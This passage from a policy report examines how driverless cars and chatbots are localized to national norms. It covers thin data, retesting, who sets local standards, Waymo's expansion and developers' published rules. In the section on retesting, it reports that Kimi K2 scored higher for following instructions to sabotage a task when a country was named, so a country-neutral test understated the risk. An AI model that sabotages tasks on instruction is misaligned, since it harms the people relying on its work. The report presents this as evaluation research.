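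Neither experiment involved a bad local habit, and no study appears to have followed a localized fleet long enough to see whether it slowed improvement in local driving. The same influence could also speed up improvement if the cars drove better than the people around them. Developers can limit the risk by excluding habits that endanger others and by remeasuring local conduct every year or two.

### Too little data for small countries

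Localization works best for countries that already have plenty of data. In the cultural part of the web text that Sahu and colleagues tagged, the 50 most frequently mentioned places included only one in Africa and one in South America. Adding languages brought in more places, but unevenly. Spain accounted for 32% of the Spanish-language cultural items that were linked to a place, compared with 4% for Chile, so a model that uses Spanish as a guide to culture will often apply the wrong country's customs.

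Having few training examples in a language can measurably harm a chatbot's performance in it. One chatbot that Ryan and colleagues tested was trained on about 1.3 million examples, only 71 of them in Bengali. The training improved its question answering in most languages but made it 8.2% worse in Bengali.

In driving, thin data can even produce the wrong temperament. Lu and colleagues trained driving models from scratch on different amounts of local data and counted how many of the resulting trips included a lane change:

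| Local data used | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% | 44% |
| 20% | 49% | 48% |
| 5% | 53% | 56% |

The real rates were close to those in the first row. A company that built a model from a small country's few recordings might therefore release a car that changes lanes too often and mistake this for local culture. Refitting the German model's weights on only about 1–2% of the local data gave 32% and 29%. For a small country, a shared model with modest local adjustments looks much safer than a separate one.

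### A new version needs new evidence

Localizing a system changes the version that developers tested. Sahu and colleagues further trained a small multilingual model on only the cultural items from a larger dataset. Its score on a test of social norms rose by 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 5. Although the loss was in mathematics rather than safety, it shows that training for one purpose can damage something else without developers noticing.

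The researchers got better results by keeping the whole dataset and adding labels for culture, place, subject and task. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised the social norms score by 8 points and the social bias test score by 6, and left the mathematics score unchanged. They added all the labels at the same time, so the gains can't all be credited to the culture labels. But supplying the place as an input to one shared model seems to disturb it less than retraining it for each culture.

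Even a shared model needs testing in each setting. Ayad and colleagues compared scores from tests that named no country with averages from tests that did. The difference was statistically reliable in 14 of 78 combinations of model and behavior, compared with about four expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when no country was named and averaged 2.72 when one was. Kimi K2's score for following instructions to sabotage a task rose from 4.67 without a country to 8.31 with one, so a test that named no country would have made it look much safer than it was.

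Driverless cars face a similar problem when they move to a new city. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands to 15 American cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. This happens even though the American cities share a language and much of their traffic law.

Collecting the safety evidence again for each country could take a great deal of driving. If serious crashes happen at random, a car must drive about 3/r kilometers without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below r per kilometer. For a rate of one per 10 million kilometers, that is 30 million kilometers. If forty national versions each needed separate proof, they would have to drive 1.2 billion kilometers in total. Much of the evidence should carry over between versions that differ only in how they use the horn,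 but very little may carry over if they accept different gaps in traffic or brake at different moments. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep gap acceptance and braking the same across countries and vary only what the local evidence supports.

### The costs compared

| Cost | Who bears it | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One pool:** local ways of writing fade | Users far from the model's culture | Agarwal and colleagues: classifier accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% | Moderate; randomized, but didn't isolate the raters' role |
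| **One pool:** weaker service and foreign opinions | Speakers of other dialects; people in countries such as Jordan and Nigeria | Ryan and colleagues: dialect gap grew from about 1 to 17.1 points | Moderate for models of 2023; weak for current ones |
| **One pool:** customs rarely come up in training | People from places with little data | Sahu and colleagues: cultural share of 65% in web text, 18% in preference data | Moderate for the decline; weak for its effect on users |
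| **One pool:** tests apply one verdict everywhere | Users whose judgments differ from the judge's | Ayad and colleagues: 12 countries agreed on 1 question in 11 | Weak; five annotators per country |
| **One pool:** blocked traffic, rear-end crashes, misread cars | Local drivers and pedestrians | Jang: driverless cars were hit about eight times for each time they hit another | Very weak for imported driving; the crashes were all American |
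| **Localizing:** stereotyping | People unlike their country's majority | Ayad and colleagues: 3 of 13 models stereotyped more when given a country | Weak to moderate; an AI judge gave the scores |
| **Localizing:** entrenched bad habits | Pedestrians and other people at risk | The truck simulator study: automated trucks affected human following distances | Weak; no long-term study of a localized fleet |
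| **Localizing:** thin data | Residents of small or poorly recorded countries | Lu and colleagues: with 5% of local data, lane changes rose from about 30% of trips to over 50% | Moderate; highways in two large countries |
| **Localizing:** safety evidence doesn't carry over | Everyone exposed to the new version | Sahu and colleagues: cultural training cost 5 points in mathematics | Moderate that behavior changes; weak for road safety |

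## Who decides which norms count as local

Before developers can adapt an agent to local norms, someone has to decide what those norms are. In 2018, Japanese law required drivers to stop for pedestrians at crosswalks without traffic lights, but most drivers did not. A company that wanted its self-driving cars to follow local norms would have had to choose between the law and common practice.

### Where the authority comes from

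In a democracy, legislators have the best claim to decide, because they decide in public, their laws bind everyone on the road, and voters can remove them. But legislatures act slowly, and traffic codes rarely cover manners, such as how long a driver should hold up a queue to let somebody in. A majority can also pass a rule that mainly endangers a minority, such as cyclists.

Some governments impose norms that many residents reject. Iran requires women to cover their hair in public, and its authorities have used traffic cameras to identify women riding in cars without a headscarf and have impounded the cars. In 2022, after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, protests against the rule spread across the country. A driverless taxi that reported women without headscarves would help enforce Iranian law, but it would be much harder to argue that it was following Iranians' norms.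 The rule probably doesn't meet Donaldson and Dunfee's requirement of majority approval or Valentini's moral condition, so calling it "local" doesn't justify enforcing it. A company could obey Iran's traffic rules but refuse to build the reporting function, or it could stay out of the country.

Regulators know more than legislators about how cars work and can demand test results, but they get much of their information from the companies they regulate. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, the British government considered requiring the vehicles to be safer than a "careful and competent" human driver. It proposed requiring them only to be as safe as one, partly because industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and partly because extra requirements could delay the cars and their safety benefits.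 Those may be good reasons, but the companies that supplied some of them would also bear the cost of a stricter rule.

Companies that run self-driving taxis have the weakest claim to decide a town's driving norms, although they have the most practical control, since one software update can change how thousands of cars behave. Dissatisfied passengers can take another taxi, but pedestrians can't choose which cars pass them.

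Panels of residents can include pedestrians. For the British consultation, researchers held six workshops in three places to ask what people thought of the "careful and competent" standard. Participants moderately supported it, and did so more strongly once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver, but they often found the phrase ambiguous. One suggested the advanced driving exam as the benchmark, and others liked the idea. Six workshops can show how people reason about a standard, but they are too few to represent a country's views. Like raters who compare ready-made responses, the participants were also reacting mainly to an option that somebody else had proposed.

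The people whose driving or ratings make up the local data may have more influence than any panel, yet nobody elected them and they may not know that they are deciding anything. Their experience of local traffic makes them a good source on the descriptive norm, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Where a place begins and ends

Even people who agree on who should decide could disagree about how large an area counts as local. National or state governments set most traffic law, but the differences between Japanese prefectures show that conduct can vary a great deal under one law. Smaller areas usually fit people's expectations better, but they have fewer raters, and a neighborhood often has no elected body that could approve a setting or answer for a mistake.

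A dispute over Bar-Ilan Street in Jerusalem shows how hard it can be to say who the locals are. The street is a main road through ultra-Orthodox neighborhoods, where many residents object to driving on the Sabbath. Israel's transport minister ordered it closed to traffic during Sabbath prayer times. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the order because the minister had not given enough weight to the needs of secular residents of the area. The judges also took the religious residents' wishes into account, and they were open to a partial closure that properly considered the secular residents. At least three groups had an interest in the street: the religious majority beside it, their secular neighbors, and drivers from elsewhere in the city who used it to cross town.

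A driverless taxi company could meet some of the religious residents' wishes by sending its cars along another road on the Sabbath unless a passenger needs to stop on theirs. It should still pick up secular residents at their doors. Changing a route imposes very little on anyone else, unlike refusing a passenger.

City governments can lose such disputes to higher levels of government. In August 2023, California's utilities commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected that the cars obstructed firefighters and buses. A state has good reasons to keep one set of rules, since a car may cross several city boundaries in an hour. But San Francisco's officials knew more about what happened on their streets, and the state could have used that knowledge without giving every city a veto.

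The appropriate area can therefore vary from norm to norm. A country is a sensible unit for the meaning of a flashed headlight, because drivers travel widely and need to understand each other. The speed at which cars pass a particular school is better decided locally, within the limits of national law. Developers may not need political boundaries for gaps in traffic if the car can respond to the width of the road and the speed of the vehicles on it.

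Minorities are owed protection that doesn't depend on local approval. Someone who walks at 0.8 meters per second needs almost nine seconds to cross a seven-meter street, instead of the usual five. If a car's local setting is based on a five-second crossing, the slower person will still be about three meters from the far curb when that time is up. People who walk slowly are a minority in nearly every town, so a survey of typical residents would do little to protect them. The British draft addresses this with a principle that self-driving vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

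Visitors have no obvious right to vote on how drivers merge in a town, and it is reasonable to expect them to follow the local custom during a short stay. But they have the same right as residents not to be hit by a car, and they need some way to learn what the cars around them will do.

### Whose driver the law has in mind

British law uses a hypothetical driver as its safety standard for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to the consultation, such drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are careless, distracted or drunk.

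The government's legal advisers had earlier proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to choose. When a later government proposed the first standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

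Under the draft's tenth principle, the most relevant to localization, vehicles should take account of the territory where they operate. Any data from human drivers should come from comparable places and be sufficiently representative of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired and attentive and who follow traffic rules.

This condition would make a large difference where most drivers break a rule. If Japan had applied it to crosswalks without lights in 2018, developers would have discarded data from the 91.4% of drivers who failed to stop. A car trained on the remaining 8.6%, who were hardly typical Japanese drivers, would have stopped every time. Under the draft's fifth principle, vehicles should also behave in ways that other road users understand, and in Tochigi that year a car that stopped might have surprised the driver behind it. The draft does not rank the two principles. In such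 a case it would make sense for the car to brake early and gently, obeying the law while giving the driver behind some warning.

The draft is not yet law. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) said that responses were due by September 9 and that the final principles would go to Parliament in 2027.

The United Nations adopted global rules on automated driving in June 2026. They require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and have the support of Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States, according to UN News (2026). That standard could mean different things in Oslo and Bangkok. Britain proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard and account for "national specificities". A revised proposal, also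 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that regulators should not presume any single method to be better than the others. Manufacturers would therefore be the first to describe competent local driving, and regulators would decide whether to accept their description.

National governments make the final decision. The UN regulation takes effect only in countries that have not given notice that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026). A parallel technical regulation covers countries such as the United States that use a different treaty. Each country may adopt all or part of it through its own procedures, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

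The UN rules also limit how assertively automated vehicles can drive, because they forbid them to disrupt traffic unreasonably. Almost any merge makes somebody adjust their speed, so a literal reading could leave a car stuck on an entry ramp. A British proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that normal interactions such as joining from a ramp are allowed even when others have to adapt. How much adjustment counts as normal will still differ between countries, so raters in two places might judge the same merge differently.

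Other jurisdictions describe good conduct in their own ways:

- **The Netherlands.** For automated lane-keeping systems, the vehicle authority is considering a definition of a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners, according to the British consultation.
- **Germany.** The Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to be able to obey the rules addressed to drivers. If it cannot avoid all harm, it must put human life first and may not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. Germany's general traffic rules also ask everyone on the road for constant caution and mutual consideration.
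- **Japan.** National guidelines from 2018 set the goal that automated vehicles should cause no injury accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Since April 2023, operators of driverless services have needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which must ask the mayors along the route for their views. The service must also benefit local residents.
- **California.** State rules have required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to obey the state's vehicle code and local regulations, except where safety requires otherwise.
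- **China.** At a UN meeting in September 2025, Chinese officials presented a test method with 398 criteria. It would hold automated vehicles to the same traffic rules as human drivers in the country where they operate, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Each of these standards describes a driver who is more careful or more law-abiding than the ordinary local one. This protects pedestrians from bad local habits but gives engineers little guidance on manners. The German duty of mutual consideration comes closest, but it leaves a court or regulator to decide what consideration means at a particular junction. Japan's procedure gives towns the most direct voice, since a mayor can tell the commission how people use a street, though the commission makes the decision.

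### How Waymo prepares for a new city

In practice, companies make most of the detailed decisions long before a court hears about them. Waymo is preparing to operate in four cities outside the United States:

| City | Stage in 2026 | Local preparation |
|---|---|---|
| London | Autonomous driving with specialists at the wheel from April | Local professionals drove tens of thousands of miles; talks with police and emergency services |
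| Tokyo | Preparing to carry riders in 2027 | Taxi drivers from a local company helped the system adapt |
| Munich | In August, mapping and tests with specialist drivers were weeks away | Mapping of the city's streets |
| Madrid | Invited residents to sign up for news | Work with national, regional and local authorities |

The company has been at work longest in Tokyo. The Asia Business Daily's *Google Waymo Robotaxi Enters Japan* reported that drivers from the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu would first drive Waymo's cars manually through districts such as Minato and Shinjuku, and that Waymo planned to train its system on the data. Waymo also planned tests on an American course laid out for driving on the left. In April 2025, a Waymo executive told reporters that the company needed to understand "what makes the driving here unique" (Claims Journal, 2025). In Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo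 riders in 2027*, Nihon Kotsu's president says its trained drivers have worked for a year to help the system adapt to the city's roads.

A few professional drivers have helped show an American company what driving in Tokyo is like. They are a sensible choice because they know the streets and their employer has reason to want them to drive well. But they spend their days carrying paying passengers, and may judge a tight merge differently from a cyclist or a parent with a pram. Developers could check this by asking people who don't drive to rate the same recordings.

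In London, Waymo used a similar method. Waymo (2025) announced plans to offer driverless rides in 2026 and said it would seek the necessary permissions from local and national leaders. By April 2026, Waymo (2026) had begun autonomous driving with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. Its engineers used the early miles, which local professionals had driven manually, as a baseline and to help train the system in a simulated London. Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* quotes the company's chief product officer on months of discussions with the police and ambulance services.

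The law has limited how quickly any company can move there. Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but nobody had used it by early September (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). London's first robotaxi service, which Wayve runs with Uber, used cars licensed as private hire vehicles, so a human had to sit at the wheel. Fortune (2025) reported that a larger rollout would have to wait until the Automated Vehicles Act was fully in force, in the second half of 2027.

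Preparations in the other two cities are at an earlier stage. Munich will be Waymo's third city outside the United States, according to Euronews' *Waymo in Munich* (2026). In late August, Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that mapping and tests with specialist drivers would start there within weeks. Waymo says on its Madrid page that it works with the authorities at every level, and it invites residents to register for updates.

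Legislators and Waymo's engineers both shape how the company's cars drive. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system in the car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break them. A second program, the Critic, looks for undesirable driving on the road and in simulation, including unsafe or illegal driving and problems of quality such as rough turns or uncomfortable braking. Legislators write the traffic laws, but Waymo's engineers tune the Critic, so their idea of undesirable driving matters a great deal where no law applies.

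In Britain, Waymo has set up a network through which disability charities and advocates can tell its staff what they need. This can reveal problems that recordings of traffic would miss, such as a blind passenger's difficulty finding the car. But Waymo runs the network and decides what to do with the advice. A town that wanted its disabled residents to have more than an advisory role would need to write their requirements into a permit.

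In Europe, a human supervises Tesla's driver-assistance system. Under the rules for such systems published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the system must be designed to follow national traffic rules when it starts a maneuver itself. When the driver starts the maneuver, the system only assists. Responsibility for following the local rule therefore passes back and forth between Tesla and its customer, sometimes within a minute. A Dutch authority approved the change to the car's speed margin, and Estonia had already accepted the system for its own roads. One country's regulator can therefore influence how cars behave in another country, where it isn't accountable to anyone. For fully automated vehicles, each member state keeps the right under EU law to regulate their circulation and safe operation in traffic, according to EUR-Lex.

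Chinese companies are expanding abroad too. WeRide began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. The principle that Chinese officials presented to the UN implies that Emirati traffic rules should govern those cars, wherever WeRide trained them. But it doesn't settle how boldly the cars should merge in a city where many drivers grew up in other countries.

### What chatbot developers refuse to localize

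No regulator tests a chatbot's manners before it answers users in a new country, so its developer's own rules matter more. OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, rank instructions by authority. In versions from late 2025, the lowest rank is guidelines, such as defaults for style, which users and context can easily change. Localization may alter those guidelines, but in OpenAI's consumer products it may not override anything ranked above them, except to comply with the law. OpenAI also rules out some uses in every deployment, including persecution and mass surveillance.

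Under these rules, a government can change more of ChatGPT's behavior than a culture can. OpenAI can make the chatbot's tone more formal if most people in a country would like that, but their approval isn't enough for it to deceive users about a minority religion. OpenAI might follow a law that restricted what the chatbot could say about the religion, unless the law amounted to persecution. This makes sense for a company that has to operate legally, but it gives an unpopular government more influence than the residents who oppose it.

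Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Under it, Claude should behave in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, and be wary of reducing the world's diversity. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and withhold its own opinions. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust many of its defaults, but nobody can remove its few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties.

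Both companies therefore adapt manners to local custom more readily than they adapt facts or protections against serious harm. But each company wrote its own rules. A user in Nairobi who thinks the "balanced" answer reflects an American idea of balance can complain or switch to another chatbot, but has no representative who can vote on the wording.

In China, the state decides which norms count as local. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. It is clear who set this standard, and it has legal force. But Chinese users can't vote the government out, and people who reject the standard can't easily argue against it in public, so a developer can't reliably tell how many of them there are.

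### Several countries in one conversation

A car may have to obey national, state and city rules at once, and the United States plans voluntary guidance on "multi-jurisdictional laws", according to GlobalAutoRegs. But a car is in only one place at a time, so a map can show which rules apply, and everyone who might be hurt by a bad merge is on the same stretch of road.

A group chat with a chatbot can include a manager in Texas, an engineer in Munich and a designer in Osaka. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany and legal in the United States. If the chatbot followed the strictest law in the group on each topic, every added country could rule out more topics. If five countries each banned 10% of topics, chosen independently at random, a chat with one person from each country would lose about 41% of topics (1 − 0.9⁵). If the chatbot followed the most permissive law instead, it could break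 the law in the other four countries.

It is usually better to consider who will act and who will be affected. If the engineer wants to know whether a contract is valid in Germany, German law applies wherever the other two live. If the manager wants to criticize the designer's work, the chatbot should explain Osaka's customs. It should give all three people the same facts. These rules won't resolve every case, because a single message may go to people with opposite expectations, and the chatbot often doesn't know where anyone is. An internet address can show where a device is, but not where its user grew up or which customs they follow.

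Chatbot users can tell the chatbot when it has misjudged them, but a pedestrian at a curb may not know that the approaching car is automated. Japan has proposed technical requirements for a lamp that would mark such vehicles, citing surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany in which about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside when a car was driving itself. A lamp could let people learn how driverless cars behave without the cars having to imitate local drivers, but it could also help people exploit the cars' caution.
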